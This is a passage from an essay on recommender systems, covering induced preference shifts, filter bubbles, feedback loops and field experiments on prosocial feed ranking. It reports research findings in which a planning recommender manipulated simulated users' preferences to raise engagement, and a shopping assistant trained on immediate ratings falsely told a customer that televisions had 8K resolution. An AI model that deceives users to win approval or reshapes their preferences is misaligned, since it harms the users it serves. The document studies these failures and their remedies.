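A platform could test whether its recommender changes users' preferences. It would randomly assign one group a recommender that plans ahead and another group one that considers only the immediate response. After six months, it would show everyone the same neutral selection for a week and compare their choices. Since the items would be identical, a difference between the groups would have to come from the users themselves. Surveys before and after would show whether users had noticed or welcomed the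 change.

### What the remedies can do

Optimizing over a short horizon removes the kinds of influence that improve a system's results only after a long time. An independent filter can do this easily by ranking items for one evening at a time, as long as its operator doesn't choose between versions by how many users come back. The operator can still use year-long tests to detect harm.

Krueger and colleagues tried to keep learners from optimizing beyond a short horizon by rotating them between copies of the environment. If one model serves a user today and another serves them tomorrow, neither is rewarded for having changed that user's preferences. This worked in their simple games but not in their simulated news recommender, so it isn't yet reliable.

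A different approach lets the system plan but penalises it for changing users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on past records of what users saw and chose, then use it to predict how users' preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has deployed. They score the recommender's choices by three sets of preferences: those users would have under that recommender, those they started with, and those they would have developed if they had seen random items. They treat the random case as a rough stand-in for natural change. The penalised versions of the recommender maximise the sum of the three scores.

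| Recommender, with simulated users | Score by current preferences | By starting preferences | By "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the planner got the most engagement by shifting people's preferences until they liked its choices, though they would have disliked those choices before the shift. With the penalty, it did best by both of the other standards. The penalty reduced the planner's engagement by 30 per cent, a loss few advertising-funded platforms would accept voluntarily. But engagement was only about 8 per cent lower than with the ordinary myopic system, and an operator that doesn't sell attention might accept that.

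The users were simulated, and the researchers made them more predictable when they held certain tastes, so that the system would benefit from manipulating them. The method also assumes that designers know how people's preferences turn into choices. A random feed also influences users, so it is an odd definition of "natural".

The main objection to a penalty is that it discourages good changes along with bad ones. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people from one with an incentive to keep them as they are, and often prefer the former. A penalised filter might withhold the statistics lessons because they change the nurse's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes limiting how far a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline, both in total and at each step. These limits allow gradual learning, but they would also allow a slow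 slide towards political rows. The nurse could help by saying in advance which changes are welcome, such as a taste for statistics. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper likewise suggests letting people express preferences about being influenced.

Asking for approval later addresses a different weakness, that people rate advice before they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on ratings from a simulated customer. When the customer rated the advice at once, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One assistant told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the three on offer had that resolution, when none did. When the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and real value rose together, and the assistant said that none of the three was suitable.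 Delayed ratings also did better in a study with human participants.

For a curation assistant, this would mean asking on Sunday whether Tuesday's articles had been useful. By then the nurse would know whether the wound-care study had helped on the ward and whether the enthusiastic description had been accurate, so the delay corrects mistakes about facts. It helps much less if the nurse's preferences have changed in the meantime, and it may make things worse, because the nurse scores two evenings of rows at 20 only after that change.

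A filter can at least avoid relying only on the nurse's later judgment. It could keep the nurse's dated requests and, twice a year, show ten items chosen using the January request next to ten chosen by the current model, with each set labeled. The nurse could then see the change and go back to January's settings, though preferring the current ten wouldn't prove that the change was good.

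## Filter bubbles: narrowing by choice and by feedback

A feed can become narrow even if its reader's tastes never change. Suppose the nurse likes nursing research and local news equally, but a year later the feed is almost all research. The filter is working if the nurse asked for this, but if nobody asked for it and the nurse hasn't noticed, the nurse is in a filter bubble.

A filter bubble is a feed that a system's filtering has narrowed in a way the user can hardly notice. The writer Eli Pariser popularized the term in 2011. A gardening site that only has posts about gardening isn't a filter bubble, because no filter removed anything. Neither is a feed that a user has set to "research only", because the user knows it is filtered.

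*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) cites a finding that bubbles appear stronger when a feed's contents are sorted into more detailed categories. For example, a nurse's feed might have a healthy mix of medicine, news and entertainment, even though every medical post is about wound care.

People often use "echo chamber" to mean a filter bubble, but the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defines it as a social structure in which other voices have been "actively excluded and discredited", a definition quoted in *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024). A nurse in a filter bubble may learn something from a hospital manager's post if it gets through, but in an echo chamber, colleagues have already taught the nurse that managers lie, so the nurse takes the post as confirmation. Showing the nurse a wider range of posts would therefore help with the filter bubble but not with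 the echo chamber.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) defines both terms differently. It uses "echo chamber" to mean that repeated exposure strengthens or weakens someone's interest in a thing, and "filter bubble" to mean that a system shows people a limited selection. By that definition every feed is a filter bubble, so two studies of "filter bubbles" may be about different things.

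Selective exposure is people's habit of choosing material that agrees with their views, which they can do at a newsstand without an algorithm. It is hard to distinguish from a filter bubble in click data, because the filter learns from what people choose. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook in which users' own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers.

### When a chosen narrowness does harm

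An extremely narrow feed can serve its user well. For example, a heart surgeon who wants to see only valve studies knows roughly what the feed leaves out and can read a newspaper for the rest.

Choosing a narrow feed can work out badly for someone whose circumstances change. A nurse who chose posts about wound care may move to a mental health ward and still be shown wound care. Someone who reads only their own party's posts can also end up with a wrong idea of what their neighbours think, and may never trace the mistake back to the feed.

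Choosing a narrow feed harms the user if the filter drops posts they would want and no other source supplies them. Users can check whether the filter drops such posts by looking at a random 50 of those it dropped. If the surgeon wants none of the 50, probably fewer than 6 per cent of all the dropped posts are ones the surgeon would want. If the nurse wants eight, the feed is too narrow for the nurse, whoever chose it. A user who enjoys posts mocking the other party might easily pass this test, because it measures only the filter's harm to its user.

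### What people leave out when they choose

The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an audit of the Twitter feeds of 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged what the author was feeling, whether the tweet was political and whether it attacked either side. They also said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

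The chronological timeline is a useful baseline because it reflects people's own decisions about whom to follow. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall (by 0.06), but they preferred the chronological timeline's political tweets (by 0.18).

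Milli and colleagues then tried an exploratory alternative. They gave each of a person's roughly twenty tweets a score of 1 if the person wanted to see such tweets, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want them. The ten highest scores made up a "stated preference" timeline, with ties broken at random. A further version broke the ties by penalising animosity. The table shows how each timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations except in the last row:

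| | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, ties broken by animosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents | 34% | 33% | 17% |

The stated-preference timeline had much less partisanship and animosity than Twitter's own engagement timeline, almost entirely because it dropped tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common in both. The stated-preference timeline also had a smaller share of tweets from the other side than either the engagement or the chronological timeline.

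This result suggests that asking people what they want may not protect them from narrowness. Milli and colleagues contrast it with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate, not just an impulse that reflection would correct. If so, a filter that accurately follows the nurse's considered wishes about politics could still remove one side of the argument.

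The stated-preference timeline was chosen from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Readers might welcome civil tweets from the other side if there were any in the pool. A platform that collects 1,700 candidates for each visit could probably find some, but this study can't show how many of them readers would want.

The tie-breaking version suggests that even twenty tweets leave some room to reduce hostility. It took half a point off any tweet with out-group animosity, so a hostile tweet that the reader wanted scored 0.5, below the other wanted tweets but above any the reader was indifferent to. Readers got just as much of what they wanted, with half as many attacks on their opponents and without the extra tilt towards their own side. This worked because many tweets were tied. Tweets in the chronological timeline scored 0.51 on average, so the average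 reader wanted more than half of them. A reader who wanted only five of the twenty would have gained much less.

People also narrow their feeds when they have live controls. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, built a political news recommender and tested it on 102 Americans recruited in late 2021. Half could only vote articles up or down. The others could also see the interests and political leanings the system had inferred for each of 11 topics, and change them with sliders. Both groups steered the system towards less politically diverse news. People with sliders who started with extreme articles tended to move towards the centre, while some who started with moderate ones moved away from it.

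The sliders did make people more aware that their news lacked diversity. By the definition above, a feed is no longer a filter bubble once its reader knows it is narrow, even if the articles are the same. This is an improvement because the reader can now decide to look elsewhere, but awareness alone can't be counted on to widen the feed.

### How a small lead takes over

A feed can also narrow when the reader has no preference. Suppose the nurse clicks on one post in ten, whatever its topic, and the feed is 55 per cent research and 45 per cent local news. The clicks will also split 55 to 45, because that was the mix on the screen. If the next feed allocates space to each topic in proportion to its clicks, the split stays at 55 to 45 indefinitely.

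Feeds usually aren't proportional, though. A ranker that fills the screen with the highest-scoring posts gives the leading topic more than its share of clicks would justify. A mild version is to let the next share follow the square of past clicks. If s is the current share of research, then

next share = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

For s = 0.55, this is 0.3025/(0.3025 + 0.2025), or 60 per cent. Repeating the calculation gives 69, 83 and 96 per cent. The table compares this with some rules that guarantee each topic a minimum:

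| Rule for the next feed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to clicks | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| By the square of clicks | 55% | 60% | 69% | 83% | 96% | 100% |
| By the square, but no topic below 20% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% reserved for each topic, the rest by the square | 55% | 56% | 57% | 58% | 60% | 72% |
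| 30% reserved for each topic, the rest by the square | 55% | 54% | 53% | 53% | 52% | 50% |

The nurse still clicks on one in ten posts of either kind, but by round 4 of the unprotected version, the feed shows so little local news that the nurse makes about 25 clicks on research for every click on local news. Anyone who looked only at the click counts would conclude that the nurse hardly cares about the town. Comparing click rates would correct this mistake, but local news makes up only 4 per cent of the 35 posts shown each evening. The nurse therefore sees one or two local posts an evening and clicks on one about once a week, so it would take months to estimate the click rate for local news with any confidence.

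A simple floor of 20 per cent stops the slide but has no effect until research reaches 80 per cent of the feed. Reserving a fifth of the feed for each topic has an effect from the start, because clicks then decide only the remaining three fifths. Near an even split, squaring roughly doubles any lead. If a quarter is reserved for each topic, clicks decide only half of the feed, so the lead stays about the same. The lead grows if less is reserved and shrinks if more is.

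Real feeds have hundreds of topics, and a filter can reserve space only for those that somebody has listed. If no one listed mental health separately from the rest of nursing, posts about mental health can disappear while nursing as a whole keeps its full share.

### What simulations add

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this kind of feedback loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. They compared several common types of recommender with an ideal one that knew how much each user would value every item. When they trained the recommenders only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, but the effect faded. When they retrained them every round on clicks that earlier recommendations had influenced, users' choices kept becoming more alike,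 but users didn't get more value from what they consumed.

Some users lost more than others. Those who got less value generally also became more similar to their nearest neighbours, and Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may lose the most, because a simple model describes them badly. A mental health nurse among surgical nurses would be in that position. In a preliminary test, weighting clicks to correct for what the system had recommended made users less alike and increased the value they got.

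Users becoming alike is different from a feed becoming narrow. If every nurse gets the same varied front page, they are all alike but none is in a bubble. If one sees only wound care and another only hospital politics, both have narrow feeds with nothing in common. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* credits this distinction to Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon. Many simulations measure only one of the two.

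In Jiang and colleagues' model, users' interests change too. Each time the system shows an item, the user's interest in it moves slightly up or down, depending on whether they click. Although the system isn't designed to change users' interests, under fairly mild conditions, interest in an item that keeps appearing drifts without limit. In simulations where each system showed five items at a time, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five that reinforced themselves most, unless the system chose items at random.

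A system that knew the user's current interests exactly produced narrowing faster than systems that had to learn them by trial and error, so better prediction made the problem worse. Showing some random items usually slows narrowing, but can speed it up by helping the system find the items that reinforce themselves fastest. The dependable remedy was to keep adding new items and limit how often any one item appears.

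These results depend on the assumption that interest keeps reinforcing itself. People get bored, though, and the nurse's interest in wound care surely has a limit. Boredom would slow the drift in interests, but it wouldn't bring back local news unless the system could discover that the nurse still wanted it.

More recent simulations start from real purchases and listening histories. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used data from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. It ran eight recommenders for two simulated years, retraining them monthly, and varied how often people followed the recommendations. An earlier version, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), had concluded that the feedback loop makes each person's consumption more diverse. The new paper finds that this depends on whether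 one compares different rates of following recommendations or tracks consumption over time. After two years, simulated users who followed more recommendations generally did spread their consumption more evenly, at least on Last.fm. But everyone's consumption became steadily less even over those two years, under every recommender.

Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the decline to the feedback loop, but they report it at every rate of following recommendations they tested, including zero. Simulated users who ignored the recommender still narrowed, so the feedback loop can't be the whole cause. Part of the explanation may be that when users choose for themselves, 40 per cent of the options the simulation gives them are things they have already consumed often. That is a reasonable model of habit, but it would produce some narrowing even without a filter.

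Another approach is to send simulated viewers to real platforms. *PersonaAct* (2026) describes an audit of the Chinese video services Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou, in which the number of categories in each run of 50 videos fell as viewing went on. This narrowing was harder to escape on some services than on others. One simulated viewer scored 0.27 for ease of escape on Bilibili but only 0.11 on Douyin.

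### What field experiments have found

Most field experiments test whether narrow feeds change people, which is a separate question from whether feeds become narrower. They nearly always test it on politics.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured what American adults saw on Facebook in mid-2020. For the median user, 50.4 per cent of content came from friends, pages and groups with similar politics, and 14.7 per cent from those with opposing politics. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Politics and news each made up about 7 per cent of what the median user saw, so most of the content from like-minded sources was presumably things like family photographs.

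Nyhan and colleagues then ran an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users for three months around the 2020 election. Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of one group, which cut those posts' share of what the group saw from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent. None of eight attitude measures changed detectably, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Most of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning rather than to opposing ones. People in the group also engaged with a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they did see.

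In a companion experiment on Facebook and Instagram, Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but again their attitudes didn't detectably change.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested YouTube's recommendations on an imitation of the site. Participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each one from four suggestions. For one group, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched. The other group got two from each side. In a separate experiment, the researchers assigned people to sequences that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, the pattern often called a rabbit hole.

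Across four experiments with 8,883 people, the slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. This is good evidence against the idea that an evening of one-sided recommendations radicalises the average viewer. Liu, Hu and colleagues say the results don't rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small, susceptible group.

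X is the exception, because its algorithm did shift opinions. But Gauthier and colleagues' figures don't fit the usual account of a filter bubble. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of political content in the algorithmic feed and 5.4 per cent in the chronological one, so by that measure the algorithm made their feeds less one-sided. It did narrow feeds in another way, by cutting news organisations' share of posts from about 27 to 11 per cent. For the nurse, whose local paper is reporting on the clinic, that could matter more than the balance between the parties.

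### What a short trial on single users misses

Feedback takes time to build. In the squared-clicks example, research gains only five percentage points in the first round, but 41 by the fourth. A trial that stopped after one round would find a difference that looked too small to worry about. Attitudes may change even more slowly. In its summary of the X experiment, the University of St.Gallen suggests that party identity may take much longer to shift than a trial of several weeks allows.

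Trials that switch an algorithm off also start too late to capture its full effect, because participants have already used it. On X, people who opened the chronological feed after seven weeks on the algorithmic one would find about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched, although this figure comes from the small group who shared their feeds. Gauthier and colleagues think this lasting effect helps explain why switching users to a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram seemed to have no effect.

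An experiment that changes the feeds of scattered individuals leaves the feeds of people around them unchanged. A nurse whose feed becomes calmer still hears about political fights at lunch from colleagues whose feeds stayed the same. Writers and politicians also have no reason to change what they post for a few thousand participants. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) added bridging and other constructive content to people's feeds for six months. For these reasons, they expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects, which is plausible but still a prediction.

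Averages can also hide large effects on a few users. If one user in ten moved by a standard deviation and the rest didn't move at all, the average would shift by 0.10 standard deviations, which the Facebook experiment couldn't have ruled out. Nyhan and colleagues found no significant differences by ideology, political knowledge, digital literacy or earlier exposure to like-minded sources, so any vulnerable group would have to be one that those measures don't identify.

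The largest gap in the trials is that they measure political views rather than whether people miss information they would have wanted. A nurse whose narrow feed leaves out a better wound dressing or the clinic's closure has lost something, but their views on the two parties may be the same. A better test would assign feeds to whole towns instead of scattered individuals and run for at least a year. Researchers would then ask people about local events and developments in their work that they would have wanted to know about, and count how many had reached them.

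## Widening a narrow feed without overruling the user

Suppose the nurse's filter can show four of tonight's seven posts. The scores are its predictions of how much the nurse will value each post. All the numbers are invented.

| Post | Score | Source | Author's posts today | Appeal to Democrats / Republicans (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wound-care study A | 0.90 | Wound-care journal | 3 | – |
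| Wound-care study B | 0.80 | Wound-care journal | 3 | – |
| Furious post about the senator | 0.70 | A stranger | 12 | 5 / 1 |
| Wound-care study C | 0.65 | Wound-care journal | 3 | – |
| Clinic story | 0.50 | Local paper | 4 | 4 / 4 |
| Defence of the senator | 0.45 | A neighbour | 1 | 2 / 4 |
| Mental health study | 0.30 | Another journal | 1 | – |

Ranked by score alone, the feed is three wound-care studies and the furious post. Designers have several rules for widening it:

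| Rule | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | Study A | Study B | Furious post | Study C |
| Exploration: pick a quarter of the feed at random | Study A | Study B | Furious post | Any of the other four |
| Repetition penalty: cut a score by 40% for each earlier post from the same source | Study A | Furious post | Clinic story | Study B |
| Source quota: one post per source | Study A | Furious post | Clinic story | Defence of the senator |
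| Bridging: replace a political post that one party dislikes with the one both like best | Study A | Study B | Clinic story | Study C |
| Representation: halve the score of anyone who has posted more than five times today | Study A | Study B | Study C | Clinic story |

A penalty is more flexible than a quota. If study B had scored 0.85, it would have outranked the clinic story despite the penalty (0.51 to 0.50), but the quota would still have kept it out.

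Bridging and representation pick the same four posts here for different reasons. Bridging removes the furious post because Republicans dislike it, while the representation rule demotes it because its author posts so much. That rule would have kept the post in third place if its author had posted only once today.

Exploration is the only rule that gives the mental health study a chance of appearing, and that chance is one in four. If the study's score is low just because the nurse has never seen such a post, the other rules won't reveal the mistake. But exploration takes up space in the feed. Suppose a tenth of the nurse's 35 posts each evening are random, and the nurse would welcome one random post in twenty. The nurse would then find a welcome one about once every six evenings, after skipping about twenty others. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) reports simulations in which random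 recommendations lowered the quality of what users found, while a more structured method, based on ordered comparisons between pairs of creators, did not. That method is designed to be fair to creators, so it may not give readers more variety.

The representation rule is a crude version of what Cheng and colleagues call a population-representative feed, which makes an opinion as visible as it is common among users. If ten people write 60 of tonight's 100 posts about the clinic and 40 others write one each, the ten account for 60 per cent of the posts but only 20 per cent of the people posting.

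### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues tested several such rules on Facebook, X and Reddit. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, took three of the entries and added two rankers of their own. Their browser extension intercepted the posts each platform was about to display, and a server reordered, replaced or added to them. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to one of the five rankers or to a control group with unchanged feeds, and ran the experiment for six months around the 2024 US election.

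In the table, an asterisk marks a result that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The middle columns are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means less hostility or worse experiences.

| Ranker | What it did | Partisan hostility | Reported experiences | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
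| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered those with insults, fearmongering or moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Added stories from 95 news outlets, up to 15% of a day's posts | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

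The ranker that also lowered toxic posts used the formula

score = bridging − ½ · persuasion − ½ · toxicity

where "persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping and outrage. Suppose a colleague's furious account of unsafe staffing gets 0.5 for bridging, because it is personal and compassionate, but also 0.5 for persuasion and 0.3 for toxicity. Its score is 0.10. A polite thank-you note with 0.3 for bridging and nothing else scores 0.30 and goes above it. Uprank Bridging, which had no penalties, would have put the colleague's post first.

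Challenging Stereotypes looked for posts such as a report that Texas produces more solar power than California. It also used people's survey answers to find posts they would disagree with from sources they usually agreed with, and the reverse. Add News gave 25% of the weight to left-leaning outlets, 25% to right-leaning outlets and 50% to moderate ones, then chose stories similar to posts the person had already seen.

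Diverse Approval came closest to the bridging rule in the nurse's example. A language model estimated how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post, and the ranker used only posts that scored at least 3 out of 5 with both. No actual Democrats or Republicans rated the posts, and the researchers didn't systematically check the model's estimates. In mid-November they also began filtering out city and state politics, which could have excluded the clinic story even if it appealed to both parties.

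Across all five rankers, partisan hostility fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is roughly as much as the gap has grown in two and a half years, but the reduction is significant only at the 10 per cent level. People seem to have warmed to the other side and cooled towards their own by similar amounts. Their general trust in other people rose slightly. Well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence and knowledge of the news didn't detectably change, even among people who got Add News.

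Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes (about 19 seconds) on X. These figures may describe only two of the rankers, because the paper's supplement lists almost identical ones for the two Uprank Bridging rankers alone, and a simple average of the five results for X is only 0.13 minutes. Still, four of the five estimates for X are increases, which suggests that making a feed less hostile doesn't necessarily reduce the time users spend on a platform.

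The extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people read social media mainly on their phones. It also did not move photos and videos that had no text. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, 3,739 completed the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so the comparison between groups is probably fair, but those who stayed may not be typical. The pooled result averages rankers that work in different ways, and the experiment was too small to show which of them reduces hostility most.

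Nyhan and colleagues found no change in attitudes when Facebook showed people fewer like-minded sources, an intervention similar to a source quota. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the kind of content matters more, and that posts from the other side may help only if they are also bridging. That is plausible, but Diverse Approval, which chose posts most directly for their appeal to both sides, had the smallest estimated effect of the five.

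### Ten days on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested a narrower change and its opposite with 1,256 American users of X, recruited in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. Posts that expressed at least four counted as polarising.

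After three days of ordinary use, the researchers' browser extension moved these posts far down some people's feeds for a week. Other people got about eleven more of them a day, chosen to match their politics. Each group had its own control group.

| Measure | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while reading, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
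| Sadness while reading, out of 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The effects on warmth were similar for Democrats and Republicans but rather uncertain, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. The emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey, a day after the experiment. Time on X, likes and reposts didn't change significantly, and 74 per cent of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

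Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with these two points, but theirs are a change in the gap between the parties, while Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party. Piccardi and colleagues also left out people who saw very little politics, and the change to the feed would presumably affect those people less.

### Correcting people's picture of one another

Researchers can run their own feeds on Bluesky. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment there with 2,000 Democrats and Republicans around the 2024 election. Participants got a chronological feed, an engagement feed or a redesigned one. The redesigned feed also started from predicted engagement, but it ranked political posts lower if they were toxic or came from people who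 had posted more than five times in 24 hours, and ranked constructive ones higher.

According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with the chronological feed. Users of the engagement feed came to see their own network as more hostile to the other party and were worse at judging how acceptable other people found toxic posts. The redesigned feed showed people less toxic content and made those judgements more accurate. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. The engagement feed didn't significantly change what people posted, liked or shared.

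According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), users of the engagement feed thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was, perhaps because they saw such posts start so many fights. The researchers had not expected the mistake to run in this direction. A quotation in Northwestern's account implies the opposite mistake, but that account also calls the direction unexpected, which fits Kellogg's version better. Users who got a more accurate view therefore learned that other people minded toxic posts less than they had thought, which is worth knowing but seems unlikely to make anyone more polite.

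The redesigned feed's scoring formula penalises toxic political posts and rewards constructive ones. That doesn't fit the description given by William Brady, who led the study. He told Kellogg Insight that the team wasn't making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself" and that the aim was representativeness. In a pilot, 2.0 per cent of the posts in the redesigned feed were constructive, compared with 1.4 per cent of all posts on Bluesky. In the study's supplement, the chronological feed matched the real mix of posts most closely. The redesigned feed may well be better to read than a representative one, but its designers had to decide which kinds of post would make it better.

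### A benefit the reader didn't request

The nurse asked for research, local news and less political anger, not for help feeling warmer towards the senator's supporters. A ranker that gives her that help anyway isn't paternalistic in the usual sense, because much of the benefit goes to other people.

This is also the main argument for making such a ranker the default. Partisan hostility harms people besides the person who feels it, so the reader's wishes can't be the only consideration. Engagement feeds already affect how hostile people think their network is, and users didn't ask for that either.

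A default also reaches far more people than an opt-in setting. Suppose a ranker raises each user's warmth by 1.5 points. If 5 users in 100 switch it on, the average gain across all users is 0.075 points, but if it starts switched on and 80 keep it, the gain is 1.2. The five who opt in are probably among the least hostile already. A default might also lead journalists and politicians to post differently, as Stray and colleagues hope. Platforms may refuse to make such a ranker the default if they expect to lose money, so the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* suggests that regulation may be necessary.

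Piccardi and colleagues' results are a good reason to hesitate. When the researchers reversed the software, it made people colder by about as much as it had made others warmer, and most participants noticed nothing. A platform allowed to quietly change its users' feelings about a political party for a good purpose could also do so for a bad one.

The rankers also depend on judgements that a reader might reject. The nurse may think unsafe staffing deserves outrage, and a campaigner may not want to feel less warmly towards their own party. A user-side filter that makes the reader's evening worse for the public's benefit no longer serves the reader.

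### When the feed gets worse for its reader

The Challenge is a real example of this, because people's reported experiences got slightly worse. The survey asked whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something bad for the world. Scores fell by 0.038 standard deviations overall. At that size, a randomly chosen person with a changed feed would report a worse experience than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 51 times in 100.

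That difference is tiny, but so is the reduction in hostility, so it would be inconsistent to count only one of them. The downside was also larger for Democrats than for Republicans (about 0.05 standard deviations versus 0.015), which is awkward for a default meant to be impartial.

Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that news can be depressing, that posts contradicting a user's beliefs can be unpleasant, and that the rankers may have removed political posts people valued. The last explanation doesn't fit Add News, which removed nothing. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge post adds that the rankers hadn't been through user testing, so better versions might avoid the problem.

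As tested, Add News would be hard to justify as a default in a filter that works for the nurse. It reduced hostility, which mostly benefits others, but it made people's experiences worse and didn't leave them better informed. The ranker that moved toxic posts down is much easier to defend. It reduced hostility by almost the same amount, with no detectable harm to people's experiences. The difference between the two rankers' effects on experiences is only about twice its standard error, so the finding needs to be replicated. But together with the greater enjoyment on Bluesky, it suggests that a filter can often serve the public without making the feed worse for its reader.

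### Between a default and a choice

An opt-in control, such as MySky's "constructive" slider, leaves the decision to the reader but will reach few people. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* presents Piccardi and colleagues' software as something readers could use to control their own feeds. Some members of the Challenge team are building opt-in Bluesky feeds based on similar ideas.

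A filter can also suggest a change and let the reader make it. *Independently testing prosocial interventions* describes an experiment in which the economist Ro'ee Levy used a survey to encourage Facebook users to follow political news accounts. According to Stray and colleagues, following outlets from the other political side reduced hostility by about 0.03 standard deviations, not far from the 0.044 for Add News. People who follow an outlet know why its stories appear and can unfollow it. But Levy's participants had agreed to take part in a study, and other people may ignore such a suggestion.

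Cheng and colleagues propose a daily ballot in which users vote on temporary priorities for everyone's feed, such as more local news. This would give a shared default some legitimacy, but the nurse could still be outvoted.

For rankers that move hostile posts down the feed, the best compromise seems to be to have them on by default, with a visible switch to turn them off. The ranker would label the posts it had moved. After a month, it would show the reader a few of them and let the reader decide whether to keep it on. A nurse, for example, might see that it had moved down a colleague's account of unsafe staffing. The reader's explicit requests would always take priority. The operator would also survey users and withdraw any default that made their experiences worse.

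Exploration and limits on repetition need less justification, since they mainly help readers find things they would want. They can be on by default, with a control for how much of the feed they affect. Add News would be an offer the nurse could accept or decline.

This arrangement lets users turn the hostility ranker off, and someone who enjoys posts mocking the other party would probably do so right away. The public benefit would shrink with each person who turned it off.

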